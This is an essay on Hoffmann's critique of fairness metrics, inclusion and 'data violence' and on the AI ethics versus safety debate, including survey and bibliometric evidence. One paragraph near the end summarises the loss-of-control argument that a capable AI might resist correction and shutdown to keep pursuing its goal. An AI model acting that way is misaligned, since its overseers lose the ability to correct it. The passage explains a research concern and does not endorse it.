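# Anna Lauren Hoffmann's critique of fairness and data violence in the debate between AI ethics and AI safety

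## Hoffmann's argument about fairness, inclusion and data violence

Anna Lauren Hoffmann, an information scholar at the University of Washington, argues that efforts to make data systems fairer or more inclusive leave in place the social hierarchies that produce harm. Her work belongs to AI ethics, which is research and advocacy on harms that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions. AI safety is research and advocacy on preventing severe harm from highly capable AI, including misuse, misalignment (a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and loss of control. Alignment is the technical work of making an AI system's behaviour match intended goals or values. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), some writers treat alignment as a third camp, while others place it within ethics or safety. Ethics and safety compete for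 the same scarce attention and funding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, trace this competition to disagreement over where AI risks come from, how large they are and how tractable they are. Across 3,555 papers, they found that ethics research focused on injustice and tangible harms, while safety research focused on anticipating the risks of AI capabilities.

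Hoffmann set out her argument in a 2019 article on fairness and a 2020 article on inclusion. Both concern systems that already sort, score and classify people, and neither discusses catastrophic risk from AI.

### What fairness research takes over from the law

Before Hoffmann wrote *Where fairness fails* (2019), computer scientists had proposed many statistical definitions of fairness. Demographic parity, for example, requires a system to give favourable decisions to different groups at similar rates, while error-rate parity requires it to make mistakes about them at similar rates. Hoffmann argues that this research copies antidiscrimination discourse, the American legal and political language of rights, due process and equal treatment. Legal scholars had documented the weaknesses of that language decades earlier, and she looks for the same weaknesses in work on data. This parallel can show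 that engineers reason as judges did, but separate evidence is needed to show whether their efforts fail for the same reasons.

Hoffmann starts with Alan David Freeman's 1978 article on US Supreme Court doctrine. Freeman found that the courts had narrowed discrimination law through their reading of fault and causation. Victims had to show fault by identifying blameworthy individuals who had broken a norm that everyone else supposedly kept, and show causation by tying the injury mechanically to what those individuals did. The courts thus treated discrimination as the misconduct of particular people, and could consider the problem solved once they had stopped that misconduct, even if the surrounding conditions did not change.

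Hoffmann sees the same search for someone to blame when people attribute an unfair system to its designers' blind spots. She anticipates the reply that researchers know bias can arise without anyone intending it. She answers that dropping intention only replaces the bad actor with "bad data" or a "bad algorithm". Researchers still look for a discrete part to repair, and they tend to dismiss whatever they cannot trace to one as history or somebody else's problem. She is scathing about firms that treat unconscious bias as something that comes from outside and believe they have eliminated it after a few all-day seminars.

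A different weakness appears when courts examine one characteristic at a time. Kimberlé Crenshaw, the legal scholar who introduced the term intersectionality, showed in 1989 that Black women lost employment discrimination cases partly because judges compared their claims with the experience of Black men in race cases and of white women in sex cases. Each of those groups had an advantage that the plaintiffs lacked. On Hoffmann's reading, the courts' categories helped make these women vulnerable.

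Machine-learning researchers tend to test fairness on a short list of protected attributes such as race or gender. Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed a way to certify fairness across exponentially many subgroups defined by combinations of these attributes. Hoffmann grants that this is an improvement but denies that it is intersectional, because the method takes the categories as given and then looks for who comes out worse, whereas Crenshaw asked how institutions produce and rank the categories. Hoffmann adds that a focus on disadvantage hides advantage. For example, a researcher can measure how much more often a system misclassifies women than men without asking how the setting came to favour men.

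Antidiscrimination law also focuses mostly on rights, opportunities and resources. Iris Marion Young and other critics of distributive theories of justice objected that this list omits the institutions that assign decision-making power and set standards of normal behaviour. Hoffmann uses an example from disability scholarship, in which a building without wheelchair access imposes a norm of mobility that excludes otherwise capable people. Two people can have equal rights, opportunities and resources but differ in whether they can use them.

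Work on data and discrimination concentrates on the same goods by studying hiring, credit, policing, sentencing and admissions. Hoffmann contrasts this with Safiya Noble's account of the degrading results that Google returned for the search "black girls". The injury was to dignity, and Hoffmann doubts that an apology, a technical tweak or even money can repair it. She also argues that data systems help form the social meaning of categories such as race, and so shape the background against which people judge whether a distribution is fair.

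Hoffmann's argument is weakest where she points to mass incarceration and growing racial wealth gaps in the United States as signs that centring rights and resources "has not worked" for the people at the bottom. Persistent inequality alone cannot show this, since those groups might have fared worse without legal protection. In the same passage she settles for a safer claim, that rights and resources may belong in future solutions but have not been enough on their own.

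### Equal error rates and unequal harm

Her most concrete objection is to error-rate parity. In 2016, Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed defining non-discrimination as roughly equal false positive and false negative rates across protected groups. A false positive is a person whom the system wrongly flags, say for fraud. Hoffmann replies that a better-off person is more likely to have the time and money to contest the mistake. She gives no figures, so the ones below are invented for illustration.

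| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People the system should not flag | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| People it wrongly flags | 100 | 100 |
| Share who get the error reversed | 80% | 20% |
| People who stay harmed | 20 | 80 |

If *f* is the false positive rate and *r* the share of errors that people manage to reverse, the share left harmed is *f* × (1 − *r*), which is 2% in group A and 8% in group B. An auditor who checks only *f* finds no disparity. To equalise the final harm by adjusting the model alone, its designers would have to cut group B's false positive rate to 2.5%, ending the equality in false positive rates that they set out to achieve. The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and make appeals work for group B.

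The arithmetic supports a narrower conclusion than Hoffmann's general thesis. Where an agency keeps records of appeals, an auditor can measure and report both *r* and *f*. Better measurement would expose the gap, but the appeals office would still need funding.

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives reason to think such gaps are common. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he writes that advocates have found it much harder to win meaningful procedural protections than to get statistical disparities fixed. Appeals require human staff, and saving on staff is a main reason for automating. His example is the Netherlands, where officials used an automated system in the 2010s to accuse people of welfare fraud. The prime minister and the whole cabinet resigned over the scandal.

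### Data violence

Hoffmann was already using a stronger term than unfairness, "data violence." The University of Washington lists a 2018 essay of hers with the term in its title, and *Terms of inclusion* (2020) defines it as the material, symbolic and other violence that data technologies and their suppliers inflict. The idea extends Dean Spade's concept of administrative violence, which mainly concerns the state. State agencies sort people by race, gender, ability, indigeneity and national origin. These categories then pass for natural facts, although the agencies helped to invent them, and through them state violence becomes part of routine administration. Hoffmann applies the idea to private companies as well, because governments consult internet firms' records and the boundary between public and private data is hard to draw.

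Hoffmann's historical examples include special censuses of the Choctaw, Creek and Eastern Cherokee peoples, which prepared the way for their forced removal west of the Mississippi. US officials used census data to intern Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Population records in Germany, Poland and the Netherlands helped the Nazis find and murder Jewish and Romani people. IBM and its subsidiaries supplied equipment and computation that let the regime expand its genocide. In Rwanda, registration systems from the Belgian colonial period aided the killing of Tutsi people in the 1990s.

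These cases help explain why accuracy and completeness do not reassure Hoffmann, though she leaves the inference to the reader. None of the harms depended on an unrepresentative dataset, and a more complete register would have helped the perpetrators more. But in each case a government had decided on expulsion, internment or murder. The cases show what such a government can do with records, so they are weaker evidence about a lender's credit score.

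Hoffmann's present-day examples are mostly of symbolic harm. Airport body scanners mark some transgender travellers' bodies as anomalies. Apps that promise to steer users around "dangerous" areas often single out neighbourhoods where people of colour live. In her view, such classifications do harm by repeating old judgements about who is deviant and making them look like objective data.

### How inclusion can do harm

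Hoffmann uses "discursive violence" to mean ways of speaking and thinking that make oppressive conditions seem normal and so weaken resistance to them. She takes this mechanism from Cynthia Enloe's study of militarisation, the subtle, gradual process by which a society comes to depend on military values and see them as ordinary. She also draws on the peace researcher Johan Galtung's idea that such habits of mind can make other violence feel right, or "at least not wrong".

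Inclusion means adding excluded people to datasets, categories or design teams. Hoffmann argues that it can amount to discursive violence. Her argument begins with a company admitting that its product has harmed people it left out and offering a more inclusive version as the remedy. People then discuss how to improve the product and stop considering whether to build it at all. Hoffmann had noticed a similar near absence of the word "no" when studying AI ethics statements with Daniel Greene and Luke Stark. Since the company's own engineers are best placed to improve the product, the admission of harm confirms their authority. The excluded group gains recognition on the company's terms, and the company gains good press and more detailed data.

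Facial recognition is one of Hoffmann's two main examples. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in 2018 that systems trained mostly on light-skinned faces often failed on darker ones. Microsoft soon announced better performance across skin tones, and IBM released a large set of face images balanced by skin tone, gender and age. In another case, contractors hired low-wage workers to secretly photograph homeless people and students to diversify a dataset. Hoffmann objects that companies could present more balanced data as progress while the uses of the technology, including surveillance, went unchallenged.

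Hoffmann's other example is the dating app Tinder. After reports that users were harassing transgender people and targeting them for exclusion, the company added gender options and filters and advertised the change under the hashtag #AllTypesAllSwipes. Hoffmann accepts that finer controls can reduce harm for individuals, but she objects that they make each transgender user responsible for managing their own safety, when the company should be accountable for it. A user must also become a "type" that the system can process before they can benefit at all.

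Hoffmann describes her reading of corporate and academic texts as selective, open-ended and provocative, and she does not measure harassment on Tinder or public opposition before and after an inclusive reform. Yet her claim that inclusion drains resistance is causal, and Narayanan, who shares much of her diagnosis, observes that it is hard to test empirically whether small improvements forestall deeper reform. The history of facial recognition is partial evidence against her claim. While Hoffmann was revising the article, IBM said it would stop work on the technology, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling it to police. She reports this in a note and calls the long-term meaning unclear. *Algorithmic Reparation* (Davis, Williams and Yang, 2021) adds that the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group whose audits had led companies to improve accuracy for darker-skinned women,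 also campaigned against police use of the technology, so the same group pushed for better performance and for an end to police use. Hoffmann's thesis allows for such cases because she says that inclusion *too often* protects existing power when no larger upheaval accompanies it, a qualification that makes the thesis more plausible but also harder to refute.

### Repairing fairness, widening it or replacing it

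Hoffmann writes that the limits she identifies in fairness research are neither absolute nor impossible to overcome, and that she is "not offering some fatal diagnosis". She asks researchers to study the institutions that data systems help to build, to examine how advantage arises as well as disadvantage, and to stop treating data as a mere input to decisions. These are directions for research and do not settle whether an agency should make a particular fairness fix.

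Ben Green, a data scientist who has worked on public-interest projects, has tried to supply that guidance. He starts from a mathematical obstacle. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 500 of 1,000 defendants in one group will reoffend and 200 of 1,000 in another. A tool flags 80% of future reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. It then wrongly flags 100 of the 500 people in the first group who will not reoffend and 40 of the 800 in the second, a false positive rate of 20% against 5%. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the tool is imperfect, it cannot have the same error rates for both groups if the people it flags are equally likely to reoffend in each.

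COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk score indicated the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

Green argues that the dilemma looks inescapable only to someone who studies the decision in isolation. One way out is to reduce the disparity, for instance through housing, education and welfare policies that lower crime in disadvantaged places. Another is to make the decision less damaging by offering support to the high-risk defendants whom courts now jail. Statistical tests remain useful where neither the data nor the decision reflects a social hierarchy. In *Algorithmic Realism* (2026), Green offers data scientists a step-by-step guide to working for social justice.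 His approach turns Hoffmann's critique into a procedure, but it asks technical staff for reforms that only legislatures and agencies can deliver.

Narayanan argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap, the state would still be jailing people for what they might do, and whether that is legitimate has nothing to do with comparing groups. He thinks fairness is a property of the whole institution that makes a decision, so looking for it in the algorithm is a category error. For example, vendors of hiring software advertise bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let anyone independently test whether its product predicts job performance. One video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score when testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Such a tool could pass every parity test and still demean everyone who has to perform for it.

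Narayanan supports using fairness metrics as diagnostics that can reveal a discriminatory system, but rejects them as constraints for engineers to satisfy. He also credits the fairness movement with some real corrections, including Facebook's changes to its advertising system. He disagrees with many structural critics about politics. He considers it a matter for democratic argument how far a company such as Amazon should go in offsetting centuries of racial inequality, and he faults fairness scholars for neglecting the work of changing public opinion.

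Davis, Williams and Yang, who cite Hoffmann, want to replace fairness with reparation. They point to a recruitment tool that Amazon built from ten years of its hiring records. Amazon removed gender from the inputs, but the tool still marked down graduates of women's colleges. A reparative tool would record gender and raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants. In criminal justice, it might raise the risk score at which a court treats a Black defendant as dangerous. If such a design proves untenable, they would keep machine learning out of the decision. Davis and Williams (2026) make the case at book length in *The Injustice of Fairness*.

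The 2021 paper acknowledges obstacles, including public hostility and laws that restrict the use of protected attributes. Hoffmann's work raises another difficulty. A reparative system needs a central record of who belongs to which group, and her history of data violence is largely about such records. Reparation may be worth that risk, but someone who accepts both arguments would need to say who holds the data and what stops a later government from using it differently.

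Researchers who work with fairness metrics now concede many of their limits. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of fairness corrections to vendor-controlled early warning systems, explicitly does not claim that the metrics can reveal structural injustice. Defenders of measurement argue that it can be useful even when it does not achieve justice. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Levy, Robinson and colleagues (2019) reply to structural critics that computing can diagnose a social problem, force people to define it explicitly, show what technical means cannot achieve, and draw public attention to an old injustice. Hoffmann's own example of facial recognition depends on such a diagnosis, since Buolamwini and Gebru's measurements came before the corporate promises she criticises.

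Seth Lazar and Jake Stone defend the stronger position that a model's performance can be unjust in itself. Their talk handout, *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), opposes "maximalists", who say we should build just societies and forget idealised criteria, and "minimalists", who leave social costs to policymakers. They argue that a model that works worse for a systematically disadvantaged group is open to moral criticism, whatever its downstream effects. They also warn engineers against trying to implement a just society by technocratic means. Their standard does take history into account. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) explains that they consider the same performance gap worse where the disadvantaged group suffers more background injustice. Hoffmann could accept all of this and still say that equal performance resolves too little.

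Tang, London and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, propose auditing contextual variables that shape people's attributes and outcomes without being traits of any one person. They report that corrections aimed only at sensitive attributes can create new structural injustice. Auditing these variables would address much of Hoffmann's complaint about isolated culprits. It would help less with the search results Noble describes, because variables that predict who gets treatment or a loan do not capture insults.

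### Whether "violence" is the right word

Critics have also called complaints about data violence exaggerated. *Data Violence*, a teaching case from the National High School Ethics Bowl, reports that some developers see biased results as unfortunate side effects of models that mostly work well, and think engineers are not responsible for the injustices their data reflect. It also gives the reply that engineers choose what to treat as normal and which cases to test, and that those choices help to reproduce the injustice. This exchange is about blame and does not settle whether "violence" is the right word, since an engineer could be fully responsible for a harm that the word misdescribes.

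Hoffmann's use of the word "violence" may be too broad. She applies it to genocide, to a body scanner's categories and, in its discursive form, to the advertising of a dating app. She has precedent in Galtung and Young, and she notes that there are other ways to theorise violence which she does not explore. In *On Algorithmic Violence* (2017), the artist and researcher Mimi Onuoha defined the term more narrowly, as the violence an automated system inflicts by preventing people from meeting their basic needs. That definition clearly covers a wrongful cut to welfare payments, but probably not Tinder's gender menu.

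Hoffmann's reasoning about inclusion mostly does not depend on the term "violence". Her account of how a company can admit harm and keep its authority would still hold if she called the result domination or normalised oppression. But the breadth of the term leaves her without a scale of severity. She separates material, symbolic and discursive violence, and says in a note that she does not mean to minimise the other forms by focusing on the discursive one, but she gives no rule for weighing one against another.

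## Where Hoffmann's work appears in the debate over AI risk

Hoffmann is not known to have published any statement on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The University of Washington Information School lists more than a hundred of her publications and talks, and none of the titles mentions existential risk, AI safety or alignment. This is weak evidence, since a talk can cover subjects that its title leaves out. The closest she comes to the subject in print is in a 2019 paper, written with two colleagues, that briefly discusses OpenAI's charter.

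### The study of AI ethics statements

Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019), in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, examined seven public statements about how to develop AI ethically. They wanted to identify the statements' "moral background", the sociologist Gabriel Abend's term for the assumptions about what ethics is and how it works that underlie particular rules. They used frame analysis, a method from communications research for finding which problems and solutions a text makes prominent and which it leaves out. Greene annotated the statements and developed a set of themes from them. Hoffmann and Stark then reviewed the themes and looked for statements that did not fit.

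| Source of the statement | Who was behind it | What the paper drew from it |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Large technology firms, with universities and civil rights groups as second-tier partners | Experts guide the work, while the public answers surveys and receives information |
| Montreal Declaration | Academics and practitioners in Montreal | The drafters raise the concentration of wealth in AI companies, then return to designing fairer AI |
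| Toronto Declaration | Human rights groups, including Amnesty International | Firms "should consider" not deploying a system if its risks are too high |
| OpenAI | At the time, a non-profit AI research company | Powerful AI is coming, and careful experts can shape its effects |
| Center for Humane Technology | Former technology insiders | The founders attack addictive products but mostly propose design changes |
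| FATML | Researchers on fairness and accountability in machine learning | Developers should be able to explain and audit their algorithms |
| Axon's AI ethics board | A police equipment company, formerly called Taser | The board advises the company but cannot veto its plans |

Greene and colleagues found that the drafters treated AI as a concern for all humanity and its harms as something experts could measure objectively. The drafters left decisions to technical experts, and sometimes lawyers. They assumed that consulting more such experts would make the decisions legitimate and that making systems more transparent would make the technology moral. They examined design choices closely but hardly ever business decisions. Greene and colleagues respond with a structural critique, meaning that they attribute harm to institutions, norms and hierarchies rather than to one faulty person, dataset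 or model.

The theme closest to Hoffmann's later work on inclusion is "better building", the assumption that the ethical response to a harmful technology is to build a better version of it. The authors found only one suggestion that a technology might not be built, in hesitant advice in the Toronto Declaration. They suggest that AI companies' involvement may explain why the statements put so few limits on the technology. That cannot be the whole explanation, because human rights groups drafted the Toronto Declaration, and they too assumed that someone would collect the data.

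Seven documents are enough to show a shared way of talking about ethics, but not how the organisations behaved. The authors acknowledge that they had no access to decisions about whom to invite, and that they are speculating when they link the narrow range of experts to the exclusion of critical researchers. Their observation that companies had begun to use their critics' vocabulary without adopting the critics' aims is better supported. As alternatives, they point to technology workers who refused to build software for war or immigrant detention, and to campaigners who wanted to move money from police surveillance to the communities being watched.

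Greene and colleagues chose documents from both fairness researchers and a company trying to build superhuman AI. They treat the two as part of the same movement and criticise both for relying on experts and better design. Their paper therefore gives little support to either side in the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety.

### What the paper makes of OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Greene and colleagues quote this definition to illustrate what they call values-driven determinism, in which people describe AI both as a force that humanity can only adapt to and as something that experts can steer. They date the statement to December 2015, when OpenAI was founded. But the definition comes from the charter, which was new when The Next Web covered it in *The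 AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* on April 10, 2018.

The charge of determinism holds up fairly well. "Inevitable" is the critics' word, not OpenAI's, and OpenAI did say it was uncertain when AGI would arrive. But it never asked in its charter whether anyone should build AGI.

The authors are less accurate about OpenAI's plans. They write that it would prepare for AGI by collaborating on "value-aligned, safety-conscious" projects in the present and near term. The phrase comes from a conditional pledge about the late stage of AGI development, which OpenAI feared would become a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI promised to stop competing with such a project and start helping it if the project came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

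This pledge complicates the finding that nobody offered "not building" as an alternative, since OpenAI was promising to give up its own bid under certain conditions. OpenAI also promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, which is a red line, though a vague one. But under the pledge, another project would still finish AGI with OpenAI's help. A different passage in the charter would have been better evidence for Greene and colleagues' argument. OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This passage treats concern about safety as a reason to build, which is the pattern they describe.

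Euronews (2026) reported in April 2026 that OpenAI would no longer honor its pledge to step aside for a safer project. Greene and colleagues had drawn on sociological research showing that ethics codes do more to defend a profession's status than to enforce consistent standards. OpenAI's reversal is one case that fits this finding, and it shows that a voluntary promise does little to bind the company that makes it.

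The paper never assesses whether AGI could cause a catastrophe, though it touches on related ideas twice. The authors recall that when the philosopher Karl Popper lectured in Vienna in 1968 on the moral responsibility of the scientist, his audience understood the title to refer to nuclear and biological weapons. They argue that the drafters of AI statements wanted a similar consensus about which threats mattered and who should respond. The comparison is about how experts come to agree and does not rate the danger of AI.

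They also question the assumption that poor ethics leads to bad design, and bad design to harm. They think it equally plausible that harm comes from corporations dominating politics, or from "the chaos of new, intelligent tools interacting in the wild". The last possibility resembles a concern in AI safety about accidents caused by many systems interacting. They do not develop it, but it suggests that their approach allows for harms that nobody designed or intended.

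### Hoffmann's talks on AI's "potential"

Hoffmann has since turned to the hopes people attach to AI. In *Something Had Been Ruined Forever*, a keynote for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Hoffmann (2020) argued that talk of "potential" idealises AI's development and discourages people from confronting the violence that data technologies have done and still do.

Hoffmann extended her critique in a 2022 talk, *Violent Potentials*. She argues that ideas of technological progress and human development have long served to justify controls on people by race and gender, and that AI ethics inherits those ideas when it appeals to AI's potential. She finds traces of eugenics, the movement to "improve" populations by controlling who has children, in both the crudest attempts to read people's character from their bodies and the most progressive AI ethics projects. In her view,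 ethicists should study how AI helps set norms, make cultural meaning and reproduce society, instead of concentrating on its "impacts". The published abstract states the link to eugenics without giving the history behind it, so it is better evidence of her position than of the link itself.

Hoffmann's criticism could extend to existential risk, although she is not known to have made that argument. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. A critic following Hoffmann could ask whose idea of a fulfilled future that definition assumes. This would be a serious objection to the view that survival matters mainly for the sake of a vast future civilisation. It would be a much weaker objection to the ordinary case for preventing extinction, because people have reasons to avoid being killed that do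 not depend on any ideal of humanity's potential.

The word appears again in the title of a 2023 talk, "Bringing Up Bot: Child, Potential, and the Domesticated Subject of AI Ethics". In 2025 Hoffmann gave a lecture at Arizona State University called "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding a Baby". The same year she and the information scholar Marika Cifor published a four-page piece, "What Do We Learn About AI If We Ask a Lesbian Feminist?", in the feminist journal *Signs*. None of these titles is evidence of a view on AI risk.

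### A citation for refusal

Fairness researchers such as Davis, Williams and Yang cite Hoffmann directly. Among critics who object to the attention that future AI risks receive, the only confirmed citation is a minor one in Klein and D'Ignazio's *Data Feminism for AI* (2024), which adapts the seven principles of their earlier book on feminism and data science to AI research. One principle is to challenge unequal power, which can mean collecting data about people whom official records neglect. But Klein and D'Ignazio warn that the people who could gain most from being counted may also be in the most danger from it, so researchers should first ask whether a technical intervention is appropriate at all.

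To support that advice, Klein and D'Ignazio cite the *Feminist Data Manifest-No*, a 2019 declaration by Hoffmann and nine co-authors, and a later paper on refusing data collection. They take from the declaration the concept of refusal, which means declining to collect certain data or build certain systems rather than improving them. They do not cite Hoffmann's articles on fairness and inclusion.

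Klein and D'Ignazio discuss AI risk under a different principle and do not cite Hoffmann there. They contrast powerful people who "sound the alarm on future hypothetical harm" with researchers, many of them women, queer people or people of colour, who document harms already under way. Their examples include LAION, a collection of images and text for training AI. Research teams led by Black women documented racist, misogynistic and pornographic material in such datasets. According to Klein and D'Ignazio, the team behind LAION took note only after white researchers at Stanford had replicated the work. If so, that is good evidence of whose warnings are taken seriously, but it has no bearing on how likely the future harms are.

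Klein and D'Ignazio also object to the gender imbalance among the signatories of an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Hoffmann's argument about inclusion would lead to a different objection, that adding more women could give the letter greater authority without changing its demands.

### The TESCREAL argument

Hoffmann's work on potential has a closer parallel in an argument by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they contend that the race to build AGI grew out of seven overlapping movements, whose initials form the acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome human limits, while longtermists give great moral weight to the people who might live in the far future.

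Gebru and Torres trace this family of ideas to twentieth-century eugenics, partly through the biologist and eugenicist Julian Huxley, who popularised the term "transhumanism". They argue that discriminatory attitudes survive among people pursuing AGI, and that these people use talk of safety and benefiting humanity to escape accountability for present harms. They want researchers to give up on AGI and instead build systems for defined tasks that engineers can test for safety.

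This history may help explain why AGI attracts its builders, and it gives outsiders a reason to question the builders' picture of a good future. It cannot show that AGI would be safe. The recommendation to build narrower systems rests partly on the claim that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and many AI safety researchers would agree. The acronym also groups people who want to build AGI quickly with people who want governments to stop it, so a shared intellectual history is a poor guide to what someone wants done about AGI.

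Hoffmann was connecting AI ethics with eugenics two years before Gebru and Torres published their paper, but the similarity does not show influence. The three are personally connected through Anita Say Chan, who co-wrote the *Manifest-No* and wrote a book on eugenics and big data. Data & Society (2025), a research institute, hosted a conversation between Chan, Torres and Gebru about the revival of eugenics in the technology industry. Gebru and Torres criticize people who want to build AGI and the philosophies that encourage them, whereas Hoffmann's targets include progressive AI ethics projects.

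## Whether the structural critique puts present harms first

Klein and D'Ignazio are among many critics who object that warnings about future AI draw attention away from people whom AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument. Its proponents fear "deferred justice", in which marginalised groups must wait for fair treatment until someone has dealt with speculative risks. Hoffmann has not made this argument, but a critic could build it on her work as follows:

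1. AI systems do harm because of social hierarchies, and not because of isolated faults in data, models or designers.
2. Talk of future catastrophe leaves those hierarchies out of the analysis.
3. Attention and money are limited, so this talk displaces work on present harm.
4. Present harm should therefore come first.

Hoffmann defends the claim about hierarchies only for discrimination and related injuries, and other harms from AI could have other causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reasons for fearing a loss of control. People find it hard to specify what they want a machine to do. Whatever its goal, staying switched on and acquiring resources would help the machine reach it, so it might resist correction. If it were much more capable than its operators, it might succeed. This could happen in an equal society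 too, although hierarchy would affect who builds such a machine and who suffers first.

Hoffmann provides a model for the claim that talk of catastrophe leaves out hierarchies, but no direct evidence for it. She argues that fairness researchers "admit, but place beyond the scope of analysis" important structural problems. Her work on inclusion suggests why such an omission might matter, since a company that admits a danger can present itself as the expert best placed to deal with it. A critic could say the same of an AI developer that warns of extinction while continuing to build AI.

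Developers' safety policies partly fit this description. *Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, reports that these policies concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most set no threshold at which racial discrimination would oblige the company to act, though NVIDIA and Cohere cover discrimination. But leaving a subject out of a policy doesn't necessarily imply that it is unimportant. Swoboda and colleagues point out, for example, that climate summits put global warming ahead of air pollution and habitat loss. Some accounts of existential risk also include hierarchy, such as Toby Ord's, which counts a dystopia from which humanity could never recover.

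Even if the first three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Work on catastrophe could take money from work on discrimination and still be the better use of that money. To rank the two, a critic has to compare how severe each harm is, how probable it is and how much a given effort would reduce it. Hoffmann does not attempt this comparison. She comes nearest in a 2020 note, written with Covid-19 and police brutality in mind, where she calls the costs of white supremacy perhaps "the most urgent" political issue in the United States.

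### Whether safety research has displaced ethics research

The claim about displacement is empirical. Silva and Oduro analysed 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. In a second pass, a model kept only papers for which ethics or safety was at least a joint goal, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

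Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while the share for ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. At the seven mainstream conferences, leaving out the three specialist ethics venues, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025.

| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in 2020 | 34 | 318 |
| Papers in 2025 | 1,282 | 1,213 |
| Share of all papers in 2025 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
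| Share at mainstream venues in 2025 | 6.4% | 4.2% |
| Abstracts that mention harm to people or social groups, 2020–2025 | 11.3% | 77.8% |

Safety grew faster than ethics, but these figures do not show that it grew at the expense of ethics. The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled while the conferences roughly tripled in size, so ethics grew faster than the field as a whole. Ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69. Ethics might have grown more without competition from safety, especially at the mainstream venues, but a count of accepted papers cannot show what researchers would otherwise have written.

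Most of the new safety research is not about catastrophe either. Three subjects account for 72% of it: interpretability (working out how a model functions internally), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, deal mainly with controlling untrustworthy systems, deception by AI, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, had already found a similar pattern in 383 papers published up to November 2023, and the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. Even if fear of catastrophe has drawn researchers into safety, many of them study the faults of existing models.

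The study's definitions partly explain the gap in how often abstracts mention harm to people. Silva and Oduro define ethics as research on harms to people and groups, and do not count catastrophic risk by itself as a social harm. They also classify work on social bias in language models as ethics, unless a paper treats it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. They call their finding that race research falls under ethics "partly true by construction".

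To get around this, they add three measures that they consider independent of the labels. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, and 55% appeared at the three ethics venues, which publish 2.5% of all the papers. These two results are fairly convincing. The third measure, how often safety papers mention race (8 in 2,182), is less independent than they suggest, because their sorting rules had already moved many papers on bias out of the safety group.

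The growth figures also depend on a narrow definition of safety. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who count robustness and explainability as safety research. Of the papers in both collections that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva and Oduro's screening put only 27% in the safety group.

The study is good evidence that the two fields look at different harms and that racial harm rarely counts as a safety problem. It is only indirect evidence about funding and policy, since it has no data on grants, budgets or legislation.

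### Whether warnings of extinction distract the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, directly tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In 2024 they ran three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely this was and how serious it would be, though not every experiment included all three ratings.

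People who had read about existential risk became more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. One result from the second experiment pointed towards distraction, as headlines about existential risk lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop.

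This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not immediately make people stop caring about bias. The experiments are weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because participants saw a few headlines once. In the ratings Hoes and Gilardi report, participants also judged each risk separately and never had to choose between them.

The experiments do not fully support the widely shared conclusion that the distraction claim is false. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites them as proof that the claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats them more cautiously, as evidence against distraction in individuals. That leaves open whether distraction affects funding, regulatory attention and institutional agendas. A minister with limited money and time may have to drop one subject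 to take up another, even if voters care about both.

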